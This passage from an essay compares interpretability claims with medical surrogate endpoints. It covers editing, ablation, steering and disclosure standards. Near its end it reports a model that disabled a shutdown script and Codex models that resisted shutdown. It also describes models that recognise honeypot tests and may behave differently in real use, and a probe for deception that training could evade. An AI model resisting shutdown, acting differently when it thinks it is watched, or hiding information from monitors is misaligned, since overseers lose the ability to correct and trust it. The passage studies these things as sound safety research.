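| Both | 0.948 |

Someone who knows the layer learns almost nothing more from the tracing result.

These numbers partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the other layers had little variation for any predictor to explain. Most of the 0.947 probably comes from the failures in the last layer. The other experiments are more informative because they left more variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five kinds of task, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

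Tracing did best on the task that most resembled it, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite the noise. The improvement was statistically significant but only about 3 points. This fits the explanation Hase and colleagues favour, which is that finding where the model carries a fact while it processes a sentence, as tracing is meant to do, is different from finding where an edit can change what the model says.

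The result therefore shows that tracing is not a good guide to where to edit, but it does not refute the claim that the traced activations carry the fact. That claim predicts where edits will succeed only if we also assume that edits work best where the fact is stored. Later work gives reasons to doubt this assumption. Wang and Veitch's edits often succeeded at randomly chosen heads, and Makelov and colleagues found that ROME's edits in some layers depend on a pathway the model does not normally use. The regressions also show why a hypothesis should be compared with a simple alternative. If tracing by itself had explained half of the variation, it would have looked like a good predictor to anyone who had not also tested the layer number.

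### Predicting ablations that nobody has run yet

*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) comes closer to the four-step test. One experiment uses 13 attention heads in GPT-2 Small that earlier researchers had connected with the name-completion task. Some of these heads copy the correct name, some work against it, and some are backups. Erramilli measured the effect of removing 160 combinations of heads, fitted several regressions to the results, and used the regressions to predict the average effects of 320 new combinations.

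The simplest regression, which adds up a fixed effect for each head, reached an R² of 0.76. A regression that uses the number of heads removed from each group, with terms for pairs of groups, reached 0.84. The pair terms can represent self-repair by the backup heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model with a different task and eight heads, terms for pairs of heads reduced the average error from 0.121 to 0.040.

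Both regressions predict the effects of interventions that were not used to fit them, even though the simpler one includes no information about what any head does. An R² of 0.76 on new ablations is therefore not by itself evidence for a mechanistic hypothesis. Since a mechanistic hypothesis is supposed to add that information, it has to predict better than an additive regression, or equally well from far fewer measurements.

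Better predictions did not lead to better choices of intervention either. Erramilli used each regression to pick the combination that should reduce the model's preference for the correct name by a chosen amount, then measured how far the result was from the target on each prompt. The average miss was 1.016 with the additive regression and 1.015 with the more accurate one. Both regressions predicted only average effects, and interventions with the same average effect can differ on individual prompts. An ablation that lowers the preference by 1 on every prompt has the same average effect as one that lowers it by 0 on half the prompts and by 2 on the rest, but only the first hits a target of 1 on each prompt.

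Choosing ablations with a regression that predicted the miss directly worked better. In a follow-up with new prompts and a target of 1, this method cut the miss by 18.5% compared with using a regression on average effects. With a target of 0.5, however, the chosen ablations missed by 46% more than no ablation would have. Researchers testing a mechanistic hypothesis should likewise check its predictions prompt by prompt.

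### How the type of intervention changes the answer

Nearly all of these ablations replaced a head's output with its average, but on Qwen, Erramilli also tried replacing it with zero. Using averages for the eight chosen heads lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 3.45, compared with 0.17 for eight similar control heads. With zeros, the drops were 4.08 and 0.53. The chosen heads matter far more in both cases, but the apparent importance of the control heads roughly triples when zeros are used.

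*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) examines such differences in a network small enough to test every part. The network models motion vision in the fruit fly. Its wiring follows a map of the real fly's brain, with 64 cell types and 604 kinds of connection between them, and training sets the remaining parameters. Dhawan disabled each kind of connection in turn in ten trained copies and recorded the effect on the network's motion estimates.

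Testing every connection in a larger model is impractical, so researchers estimate the effects from gradients, which show how the output responds to very small changes. Dhawan compared one such method, edge attribution patching, with the measured effects. The method must assume a replacement for the signal a connection carries, either no signal or an average one. In the main experiment, the real intervention replaced the signal with its average over other films.

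| | Estimates that assume the same replacement | Estimates that assume zero |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with measured effects | 0.872 | 0.126 |
| Chance of ranking a top-20 connection above another | 0.970 | 0.933 |

The estimates that assumed zero barely predicted how the effects compared in size across all 604 connections, but they still ranked the most important connections near the top. They can therefore help someone choose which connections to study, but they don't predict effects well enough for the four-step test.

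One kind of replacement was misleading. When Dhawan replaced each signal with its average over the same film shown to the network, a search in 16 of 20 attempts found tiny circuits, with a median of 4.5 connections, that seemed to reproduce the network's motion responses. Only three of these circuits contained any path from the light receptors to the output. The others could not carry information from the receptors to the output, so the averages had supplied the information about the film's motion.

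Results also varied between copies of the network that shared the same wiring and training task. Dhawan searched all 50 available copies for a small set of cell types that would preserve the tuning of T4 and T5, the fly's motion-detecting cells, and succeeded in 25. In another test, with the output of T4 and T5 silenced, 40 copies reproduced their usual response to at most two of eight films, but two copies did so for six. A hypothesis that correctly predicts the effect of every intervention on one trained network may therefore fail on another that performs the same task.

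### What counts as the same class of intervention

Every prediction made with this method depends on the next intervention resembling the earlier ones. Stijven and Gilbert formalize this assumption by treating the available trials as a random sample from a population of trials, and the conclusions extend only to further trials from that population. In their study of COVID-19 vaccines, the population is all the large trials that researchers could have run in 2020 and 2021. They admit that this definition is vague, but it excludes vaccines that work by a different mechanism and trials against later variants of the virus.

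A surrogate that works across a population of interventions can fail for one outside it, as bone density did for fluoride. Fluoride raises bone density, and before the 1990s it looked like a promising treatment for osteoporosis. A large trial then found that it did not reduce fractures. The Institute for Progress explains that fluoride changes the mineral in bone, making it denser but more brittle. Nearly all other osteoporosis drugs slow the cells that break bone down or stimulate those that build it, and the added bone is sound. Density therefore indicates strength when a drug works through these cells, but it did not for fluoride, and no number of trials of the other drugs could have revealed this.

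A class can still be broader than a single type of drug. Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, part of the SABRE project, conclude that total hip BMD applies to drugs with different mechanisms of action. The FDA's qualification does not name a drug class either. Whether BMD is a valid surrogate seems to depend on whether the treatment preserves bone quality, and researchers could identify this condition only after they understood why fluoride had failed. Understanding the mechanism is therefore useful even for a purely statistical surrogate, because it helps predict where the statistical relationship will fail.

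The equivalent of fluoride in a network is an intervention that changes a mediator's reading without changing what the reading normally indicates. Suppose a probe's reading predicts deceptive answers across many patches and ablations, and a developer then trains the model to keep the reading low. Training may make the model more honest, or it may move the same information to a direction that the probe doesn't read. The earlier interventions don't show which will happen, because none of them rewarded the model for changing the reading. Fine-tuning can also change the layers after the mediator, so the argument that fixed weights give a fixed link between mediator and answer no longer applies.

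Mixing classes can create the appearance of a good surrogate where none exists. Schultzberg gives an example with two classes of intervention. Within each class the effects on the surrogate and on the outcome are unrelated, and both have a variance of 1. The average effects are −3 on both measures in one class and +3 on both in the other. Pooling the classes adds 9 to each variance and 9 to the covariance, so:

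pooled R² = 9² ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.81

The same thing could easily happen with steering. Strong interventions tend to change both the mediator and the behaviour more than weak ones do. A researcher who pools small patches with large steering vectors may therefore get a high R² even if the change in the mediator doesn't predict the change in behaviour within either group.

For this reason Schultzberg insists that teams define their classes before estimating anything and never pool across them. That rule suits a company that will keep making the same kinds of change. Supporting a claim about mechanism takes more evidence, because a real mediator should affect the behaviour in the same way whether it is changed by patching, ablation or steering. The researcher should therefore report the regression within each type of intervention, then leave out one type at a time and predict its effects from the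 others. If a mediator passes only the first check, it is a useful predictor for familiar interventions. Passing both makes it a more plausible mechanism, because patching and steering are unlikely to have the same side effect, just as different drugs that lower LDL are unlikely to share one.

The second check has a much smaller sample than it seems to. A researcher with 300 interventions of five types has 300 data points for predicting the effect of another intervention of a familiar type, but only five for judging how well the relationship carries over to a new type.

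## Stating the claim, its assumptions and its scope in advance

A regulator who accepts a surrogate also has to decide which patients and drugs the acceptance covers. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group sorts surrogates into three grades. An effect on a validated surrogate can support approval of a drug without further studies of its benefit to patients. An effect on a reasonably likely surrogate can support only accelerated approval, and the company then has to run trials to confirm the benefit. An effect on a candidate surrogate can't support either kind of approval.

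The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* shows how narrow the context of use can be. Each row gives a disease, a group of patients, a surrogate, a type of approval and a drug mechanism. Blood pressure has three rows. The row for hypertension covers drugs with any mechanism. The row for raising blood pressure in patients with shock covers two kinds of drug, and the row for reducing bleeding during surgery covers drugs that widen blood vessels. Removal of amyloid appears only for accelerated approval of monoclonal antibodies in patients with mild impairment or mild dementia. The FDA warns companies not to assume that a surrogate accepted in one setting is appropriate in another.

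By comparison, "this vector controls refusal" fills in only one column. A complete entry would name the model, the kinds of prompt, the type and strength of the intervention, and what people may use the result for.

### What confirmatory trials found

The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992 for serious diseases and has used it most for cancer drugs. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, traced 167 approvals from 1992 to 2022, each for one drug in one type of cancer. By August 2024, 102 of them (61%) had become regular approvals, 31 (19%) had been withdrawn, and 34 (20%) were still undecided. Of the 133 decided approvals, 112 had relied mainly on the response rate, the share of patients whose cancer responds to the drug, and 90 had been based on trials without a comparison group.

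A drug can receive regular approval without a trial showing that it benefits patients. In AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), 63% of 46 accelerated cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017 had become regular approvals after more than five years, but only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. One reason is that the confirmatory trial may measure another surrogate. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happened in more than half of accelerated approvals.

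Naci and colleagues also studied about 179,000 people insured by Medicare, the US public programme for older adults, who received cancer drugs through accelerated approval. Of these, 45% took a drug for a use in which it had been shown to lengthen life. The researchers estimated that three approvals produced 68% of all the years of life gained. Accelerated approval therefore helped some patients a great deal, but the surrogate did not predict which drugs would do so.

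The evidence is also thin for many surrogates outside cancer. Wallach and colleagues (2024) examined 37 markers that the FDA lists for chronic diseases. Emory University reports that 22 had no published meta-analysis of how well they track any clinical outcome. For the rest, RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that 59 pairs of marker and outcome had a published R², and the evidence was strong for 10 of those pairs. A surrogate without a meta-analysis may still be good, but nobody has pooled the trials to find out.

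Regulators sometimes accept a surrogate in a new context before anyone has tested it there. *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval* counts about 194 uses of surrogates since 1992. About a third were the first use of that surrogate in that type of cancer, and in those cases its association with survival was often weak or absent.

### Checklists for trials that use a surrogate

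Two checklists from 2024 ask researchers to be open about such gaps. SPIRIT-Surrogate covers the protocol, which a team writes before a trial begins, and CONSORT-Surrogate covers the report of the finished trial. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, set out nine items. A protocol should:

1. say that the main outcome is a surrogate, and name the outcome it replaces;
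2. explain why the trial uses a surrogate at all;
3. list the other surrogates the team considered, and why it chose this one;
4. give the evidence that the surrogate is valid, both generally and for this treatment, disease and population, or admit that there is none;
5. say whether the trial is large enough to detect an effect on the surrogate that would predict a benefit;
6. say whether the trial is large and long enough to reveal harms;
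7. describe any plans to check the result against the real outcome;
8. say whether and how participants will learn that the trial uses a surrogate;
9. explain how other researchers can obtain the data.

CONSORT-Surrogate repeats most of these items. It also asks authors to identify the surrogate in the abstract and to interpret the result in light of what is known about the surrogate's validity.

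The fourth item is the closest to a context of use. One example is a trial of renal denervation, a procedure that disables nerves around the arteries of the kidneys, with blood pressure as the surrogate. Blood pressure has excellent evidence as a surrogate, from a meta-analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 participants. But those trials tested drugs, and Manyara and colleagues add that more evidence is needed before assuming the same relationship for denervation.

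The checklist uses an adapted example for its eighth item because no published protocol could be found to illustrate it. The checklist doesn't require a team to change its trial or meet any standard of validation, so a team can comply by reporting that it has no evidence for its surrogate.

### Lin and Liu's audit of interpretability papers

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want a similar rule for interpretability papers that make causal claims. They take it from econometrics, where authors usually state their "identification assumptions", the assumptions under which their data can establish a cause. Despite the name, these assumptions are needed for claims of mediation and natural use as well as for claims of identification (that a mediator is unique or has a particular meaning).

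Lin and Liu first examined ten prominent papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some in passing. Five treated a validation score, such as the size of an ablation effect, as support for a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true. Another three did so in part, with caveats. The remaining two, the conference paper by Makelov and colleagues and a study of probing methods by Canby and colleagues, set out to show how such scores can mislead.

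The sample was small and deliberately chosen, and one person coded it, so it can't show how common the practice is. A missing section is also a crude measure. The paper by Makelov and colleagues counts as lacking one, although much of it tests whether a patch opens a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

In a second audit of 30 papers, two coders also found no such section. This adds very little, because the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract and publication details. They could not have seen a section in the body of a paper, so the count was almost bound to be zero. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the coders did not use full texts but still call the finding robust.

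The coders also disagreed often about how much each paper disclosed. They gave the same answer for 57% of papers, when chance would have produced about 42%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26. Lin and Liu see this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but an unclear coding rule would have the same effect. The number of papers that used a validation score in place of an assumption was 19 or 26, depending on how the disagreements were settled.

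The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu ask authors to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is about a cause or an association.
2. Name the method that is supposed to establish the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusion changes if it is violated, or say what finding would count against it.
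5. Discuss what remains of the conclusion if the key assumptions fail.

They also list the assumptions that common methods need. For patching and sparse autoencoders, these are:

| Method | Assumption | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Circuit completeness | The chosen parts include every route to the behaviour |
| Activation patching | Pathway exclusivity | The patch does not open a dormant pathway |
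| Activation patching | Metric sufficiency | The score captures the property that the claim is about |
| Sparse autoencoder | Basis recoverability | The features are the model's own, not one of many possible ways to divide up its activations |
| Sparse autoencoder | Atomicity | The features do not split into simpler ones |
| Sparse autoencoder | Monosemanticity | Each feature stands for one concept |
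| Sparse autoencoder | Feature completeness | The features include everything that affects the behaviour |

Researchers can test some of these assumptions directly. Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one. Lin and Liu conclude that basis recoverability fails. The smaller autoencoder may instead have lacked room for the missing features, which would violate completeness. But Leask and colleagues also found that features of the larger autoencoder could be broken down into combinations of others, which is hard to reconcile with atomicity.

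The assumptions a paper needs depend on what it claims. The claim that a patch controls a behaviour requires only metric sufficiency. A claim about natural use also requires pathway exclusivity. Circuit completeness matters mainly for the claim that there is no other route. If a paper lists all three regardless of its claim, readers cannot tell which one to worry about.

### Different evidence for different claims

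Lamsiyah and colleagues start from the claim instead of the method. They grade the evidence for four kinds of claim about a sparse autoencoder's features:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description of the feature is right | A label based on selected examples | The description predicts when the feature is active on new examples | It also survives hard counterexamples and separates the feature from similar ones |
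| The feature predicts something | A correlation in the training data | Good predictions on new data, against a relevant baseline | Predictions that generalize, with equal supervision for the baseline and checks for confounding |
| The feature has a role in the mechanism | It is active at the right time, or an uncontrolled edit changes behaviour | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Controls for reconstruction error, inputs that differ only in the relevant meaning, and tests of other pathways |
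| The feature is useful for control | A few selected successes | Better results than a baseline, with side effects measured | Equally well-tuned alternatives, and tests of robustness and persistence |

Each grade applies to a claim in a stated setting rather than to a whole paper, much as a regulator grades a surrogate for one context of use. Evidence about the same feature can therefore be strong for one claim or setting and weak for another.

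An autoencoder rebuilds activations imperfectly, so replacing an activation with an edited reconstruction changes more than the chosen feature. The control for reconstruction error corrects this by adding back what the reconstruction missed. Suppose an activation is 10, the autoencoder rebuilds it as 9, and editing a feature raises the rebuilt value to 11. Inserting 11 changes the model's activation by only 1, although the edit added 2. Adding back the missing 1 gives 12, so the activation changes by the intended 2.

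The last row matters because a feature can seem effective until someone tries a simpler method. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark on making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. Steering with autoencoder features scored 42.3, while steering with the difference between average activations scored 84.5. The two methods used different layers, so the gap isn't entirely due to the features.

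The third row is too generous in counting a targeted edit with the predicted effect as moderate evidence of a role in the mechanism. Wang and Veitch's optimized edits often had the predicted effect at randomly chosen heads. The table does not directly account for how often such an edit would succeed if the hypothesis were false.

### Deciding beforehand what would count as failure

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, makes that number part of the test. The paper examines whether a model that explains its answer draws on whatever caused the answer. To create a known cause, Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models mentioned the expert in only 0.4%, 1.8% and 6.4% of their explanations.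 A model might still use the cue internally when it explains its answer, without saying so.

To test this, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that encoded which option the expert had named, then either erased the activation along it or replaced it with the value it would have had if the expert had named another wrong option. Neither edit has an adjustable strength that a researcher could increase until an effect appeared. Eftekharizadeh used the layer where the cue was easiest to decode, rather than the one where the edit worked best, and split the items into three sets, two for building and selecting the method and one for a single final test.

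The effect is measured as a fraction of what happens when the cue itself changes, so 1 means that the edit moved the model's next-word probabilities as far as a different cue would. Before opening the test set, Eftekharizadeh fixed three conditions for a pass:

1. The confidence interval for the effect must exclude zero.
2. Control directions that carry no information about the cue must reproduce less than half of the effect, even at the upper end of the 95% interval for that share.
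3. The controls' own effects must lie between −0.10 and 0.10.

One kind of control was a random direction that matched the natural spread of the activations. The other was a direction found by the same fitting procedure after the cue labels had been scrambled.

The Llama-3.2-3B result shows why the second kind of control matters. The direction predicted the cue very well, with an R² of 0.95, and erasing it had an effect of 0.0028, clearly larger than that of the random direction in all three repetitions. With only the random control, the result would have looked like a success. But the scrambled-label direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so the result failed the second condition. The two Qwen models also failed. One showed no effect, and the other showed a tiny effect that was often smaller than those of the controls.

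A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed when the activation was replaced, with an effect of 0.00047. But the edits along the cue direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those along the random one, which could explain the larger effect. Changing the rule after seeing this would have defeated its purpose, so Eftekharizadeh reports the pass along with this problem.

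This result reveals a gap in the rule. It sets no minimum effect size, so an edit can pass with less than 0.05% of the effect of a real change of cue. The third condition also had no influence on the outcome, because its limit of 0.10 is about 35 times the largest effect of the cue direction. Both flaws could be fixed before the next study, but not for this one.

In Eftekharizadeh's terms, a failure means only "not established", because the model may use the cue through another layer or in a form that a single direction does not capture. A pass would also be ambiguous. The answer under discussion stays the same when the cue changes, so the expert goes from agreeing with it to contradicting it. An edit might affect the model's representation of whether the expert agrees with the answer, rather than its representation of which option the expert named.

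### A statistical guarantee and its limits

Researchers often watch an experiment's results as they arrive and stop once the score looks good. But an ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. Someone who keeps checking will eventually see a good result by luck.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a remedy. The researcher first states which inputs and which interventions the claim covers, and how often each should occur. The quantity to estimate is then:

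θ = average of Y(x, i), for inputs x drawn from D and interventions i drawn from Π

Y is a score between 0 and 1 for one run of the model, D is the stated distribution of inputs and Π is the stated distribution of interventions. Asiaee calculates a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals rather than a single one. The probability that every interval in the series contains θ is at least 95%, however often the researcher checks the results.

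The guarantee has a price. For a fixed sample of n runs and an error rate δ, a standard margin is:

√(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n)

With 2,000 runs and an error rate of 5%, the margin is 0.030. The simplest version that allows constant checking has a margin of 0.070. A more refined version accounts for how much the scores vary, and its margin was about 0.005 in a test on GPT-2 Small.

In that test, which used the name-completion task, Asiaee corrupted the prompt, restored selected attention heads to their normal activations, and measured how much of the normal behaviour returned. To certify a recovery of at least 90%, 102 runs were enough for a circuit of 13 heads, while a circuit of only 3 heads needed 110.

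The certificate therefore does not help decide which of these circuits is the mechanism. Both recover the behaviour reliably, and a dormant pathway that recovered it as reliably would receive the same certificate. Asiaee states that the method estimates a stated quantity accurately but does not establish that the quantity captures the causal structure of interest. The method also assumes that the researcher chose the circuit beforehand. Anyone who scans many circuits and reports the best needs a stricter error rate for each.

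The results also depend heavily on Π. In an experiment on a network that recognizes handwritten digits, Asiaee replaced one layer with a version half its size and swapped some of its units' values between images. The smaller network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. The claim that the smaller network is faithful is therefore true or false only for a given severity of intervention, which the context of use specifies.

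### A steering claim written to this standard

Li and colleagues' result on LLaMA-7B could be stated like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | Adding the truthfulness vectors at 48 selected heads causes LLaMA-7B to give answers that score higher for truthfulness and informativeness. This is a claim of control. |
| Context of use | LLaMA-7B, questions like those in TruthfulQA, and the tuned steering strength, for improving answers but not for monitoring the model |
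| Evidence | The score rose from 30.5% to 42.3%, compared with 31.2% for random directions at the same heads |
| Main assumption | The scoring is as accurate for steered answers as for unsteered ones |
| What would count against it | People who do not know which answers are steered find them no more truthful |
| If the assumption fails | The vectors raise the score, but may not make the answers more truthful |
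| Not claimed | That the unsteered model uses these heads to represent truth |

If the researchers later wanted to make the claim in the last row, they could first commit to a test. On new questions, they would hold the unsteered model's activations along the learned directions at their average values and measure how far its preference for true answers fell. They would repeat this with directions built from shuffled labels, at the same heads and with edits of similar size. The drop for the learned directions would have to be at least twice the drop for the shuffled-label directions, and at least as large as a minimum meaningful drop set in advance. Otherwise, they would report that natural use was not established, but not that it was false, because other heads might have compensated.

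### Does disclosure make a claim any truer?

One objection is that stating the claim, its assumptions and its scope in advance adds paperwork but doesn't change whether a model uses a direction. Lin and Liu accept that such sections could become boilerplate, and answer that reviewers should look for real assumptions and real tests. Medicine gives some reason to doubt that answer, because a label has little effect when nobody acts on it. The FDA labels accelerated approvals openly, yet some became regular approvals without a confirmed benefit to patients.

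Stating a claim and its assumptions in advance does let other people check them. Wallach and colleagues could count the surrogates that had no meta-analysis because the FDA had published a list of surrogates. Similarly, readers who know that a claim depends on pathway exclusivity can tell which experiment could overturn it.

A success is stronger evidence for a hypothesis when the researcher fixed the test in advance. Suppose a false hypothesis passes any one test 5% of the time, and a researcher can run ten independent tests and report whichever succeeds. The chance that a false hypothesis passes at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A true hypothesis would almost certainly pass at least one, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 ÷ 0.40 = 2.5, and a success raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.71. If the researcher names one test beforehand, and a true hypothesis passes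 it 90% of the time, the ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18 and the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.95.

In Eftekharizadeh's study, erasing the cue direction in Llama-3.2-1B had an effect of 0.0018 on the data used for selecting the method, with an interval that excluded zero. On the test data, the effect was −0.0006, and the interval included zero. If the study had stopped after the first result, that result would have been recorded as a finding.

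A more practical worry is that authors will reword their claims to avoid the work. Lin and Liu apply their rule only to papers that use causal language, and let the rest describe their results as associations. Eight of the ten papers in their first audit already made their causal claims only by implication. Authors can escape the rule by writing vaguely, so it could lead to more vague writing unless reviewers enforce the first requirement and make every author say which kind of claim they are making.

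## When a working intervention is enough without an explanation

Claiming that an intervention controls a model's behavior requires less evidence than claiming to know the mechanism, and control is often all people want. If a steering vector makes a model's answers more accurate without harming its other behavior, users benefit even if no one knows why it works. Doctors have prescribed drugs on the same basis for most of the history of medicine.

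### Drugs that worked before anyone knew how

In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that lithium calmed ten patients with mania. He suspected that a toxic excess of some substance in the body caused mania, and had been injecting guinea pigs with uric acid compounds to investigate. He used lithium urate because it dissolves easily. The lithium made the animals placid, possibly because the dose was poisoning them. Cade's theory was wrong, and researchers still disagree about how lithium works, but randomized trials later showed that it helps prevent relapses of bipolar disorder.

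Surgeons began using ether in the 1840s, and scientists still can't fully explain how anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. Aspirin had been on sale for more than seventy years when John Vane showed in 1971 that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, chemicals that contribute to pain and fever. Patients would have gained nothing by refusing aspirin until then. Requiring a known mechanism also doesn't guarantee safety, as the deaths in CAST showed.

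### Whether a cause needs a mechanism

Philosophers disagree about whether a difference in outcomes is enough even to show that a treatment works. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argue that a causal claim in medicine typically needs evidence both that the cause makes a difference to the effect and that a mechanism connects them. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. A hidden common cause can produce a difference without any causal link between the two, and a real mechanism may make no overall difference because another one cancels it.

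In 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in chlorinated lime after autopsies. The death rate among mothers fell from 18% in April to about 2% in June. Many colleagues were unconvinced, partly because the proposed cause, particles from corpses, did not fit their theories of disease. Most doctors accepted the idea only after germ theory provided a mechanism. That fits Russo and Williamson's account of how medicine settles causal claims, but the fall in deaths was large enough to give doctors good reason to wash their hands before the mechanism was known.

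Phyllis Illari (2011) pointed out that "evidence of a mechanism" can mean evidence that some mechanism exists or evidence of what it is. A good randomized trial can provide the first kind without the second, because it makes explanations other than a causal link unlikely. A steering experiment provides the first kind almost automatically, because the vector can affect the answer only through the network's later computations. A successful intervention must therefore have some mechanism, but researchers dispute which one.

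Jeremy Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning in Health Care Decision Making*, is more sceptical of mechanisms, because doctors' knowledge of them is usually incomplete and bodies respond to treatment in ways nobody foresees. He still accepts an argument from mechanism to outcome if the chain has no missing links and the argument allows for this complexity. Interpretability researchers can more easily meet the first condition, since they can record every activation between an edit and the answer. The second condition is still difficult to meet, as self-repair shows.

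### Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks after finding progress disappointing. The team now chooses a "North Star", a meaningful step towards making advanced AI go well, and measures progress towards it empirically with a proxy task. Researchers start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, and try more complex ones only when those fail.

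*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* supports this with the team's experience of sparse autoencoders. In 2024 the team spent months improving how accurately autoencoders reconstruct activations, without knowing how much accuracy would make them useful. It learned more from proxy tasks. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be largely false. The team thinks that without such a test, it would have struggled to conclude confidently that the method deserved less effort.

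Another of the team's examples shows how easily people treat a practical success as an explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script in the environment where it was solving maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and comply with the shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, and they concluded that it had simply been confused.

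This is reasoning *ex juvantibus*. A model with some reluctance to be shut down might also obey a sufficiently clear order, so the instruction's success does little to show whether the model was confused or reluctant. The model's written reasoning is better evidence of confusion. The cause doesn't matter if the aim is only to make this model comply in this environment, but it matters for the next model. Palisade, a research group, later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the instruction.

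A proxy task can also test understanding. It can be as simple as using a hypothesis to predict an intervention's effect, and the team's post calls a correct prediction "evidence your understanding is real". That evidence may be very weak, as Wang and Veitch's successful edits at random heads showed.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the programme judges its work by two standards, understanding and improvement on a metric, and that the second tends to take over. Methods that look inside a model require more resources than methods that don't, yet they have to beat them on the same metric. Research then survives by winning that comparison, whether or not it taught anyone how models work. The worry is reasonable, but the paper's remedy, committing to one standard or the other, seems too strict. A team can use both if it reports them separately and doesn't count a better score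 as a better explanation.

### Equal scores and different decisions

Even someone who cares only about results has to decide which results to count. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, studied how language models choose between calling an external tool, asking for missing information, answering directly and declining. With four options, an intervention can move a model from one wrong choice to another.

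In one experiment, Qwen3-8B had wrongly called a tool in 87 cases where it should have declined. Li and Li compared steering its activations with directly shifting the scores of its possible actions:

| | Steering | Shifting scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cases moved off the wrong choice | 52 | 58 |
| Moved to the right choice | 38 | 37 |
| Moved to another wrong choice | 14 | 21 |
| Net gain | 38 | 35 |

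The net gains are nearly equal, but shifting the scores changed at least six decisions that steering did not, and it moved more cases from one wrong choice to another. That last difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that steering is better. It does show that two interventions can produce nearly the same net gain by changing different decisions.

Li and Li tried 59 random directions of the same strength, and none moved more than 8 cases to the right choice, so the steering result was not due to the strength of the push alone either.

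A result for Phi-3.5-mini is more worrying. The intervention corrected 107 of the 200 wrong decisions on which it was active, but it also spoiled 52 of the 93 correct ones. The net gain of 55 correct decisions depends on errors making up 68% of the decisions affected. Since the intervention corrects about 54% of errors and spoils about 56% of correct decisions, it would do more harm than good if errors made up less than about 51%. A company whose users gave the model easier tasks could therefore make the model worse by deploying the intervention.

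Researchers can discover this by counting where each decision went, without knowing the mechanism. This supports the pragmatic view, provided that they keep the counts rather than reducing them to a single score.

### When the explanation matters

An explanation becomes useful when someone has to predict what will happen in an untested situation. Prostaglandins also protect the stomach lining, so Vane's discovery explained why aspirin can cause bleeding there. It gave doctors a reason to expect the same problem from other drugs that block prostaglandins, such as ibuprofen.

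An explanation also helps when people combine interventions. Thiazide diuretics, a common treatment for high blood pressure, make the kidneys retain lithium, which can build up to toxic levels in the blood. Doctors can foresee this because they know how the body removes lithium, although they don't know how lithium stabilizes mood. The explanation has to cover only the part of the system where the two drugs interact.

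Steering vectors pose the same problem. Suppose two vectors each cut a model's error rate from 20% to 10%. If they correct different errors, using both could bring the rate close to zero. If both raise the same internal variable, the second may add nothing, or it may push the variable to a level the model never reaches naturally and cause new errors.

An explanation is most needed when someone uses the changed behaviour as evidence about the unmodified system. For example, a patient's recovery on lithium does not show that the patient had a lithium deficiency.

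### Steering a model to treat a test as real

Developers test whether a model will misbehave by putting it in invented situations, called honeypots, that give it an opportunity to do so. Models increasingly recognize these situations as tests. A model that behaves well because it detects a test may behave differently in real use, so researchers have tried suppressing that recognition and observing what the model does.

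Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes the best-documented attempt. The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers then steered the model away from each direction, one at a time.

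| Scenarios | Model said it was a test, without steering | Misaligned actions without steering | Misaligned actions with steering |
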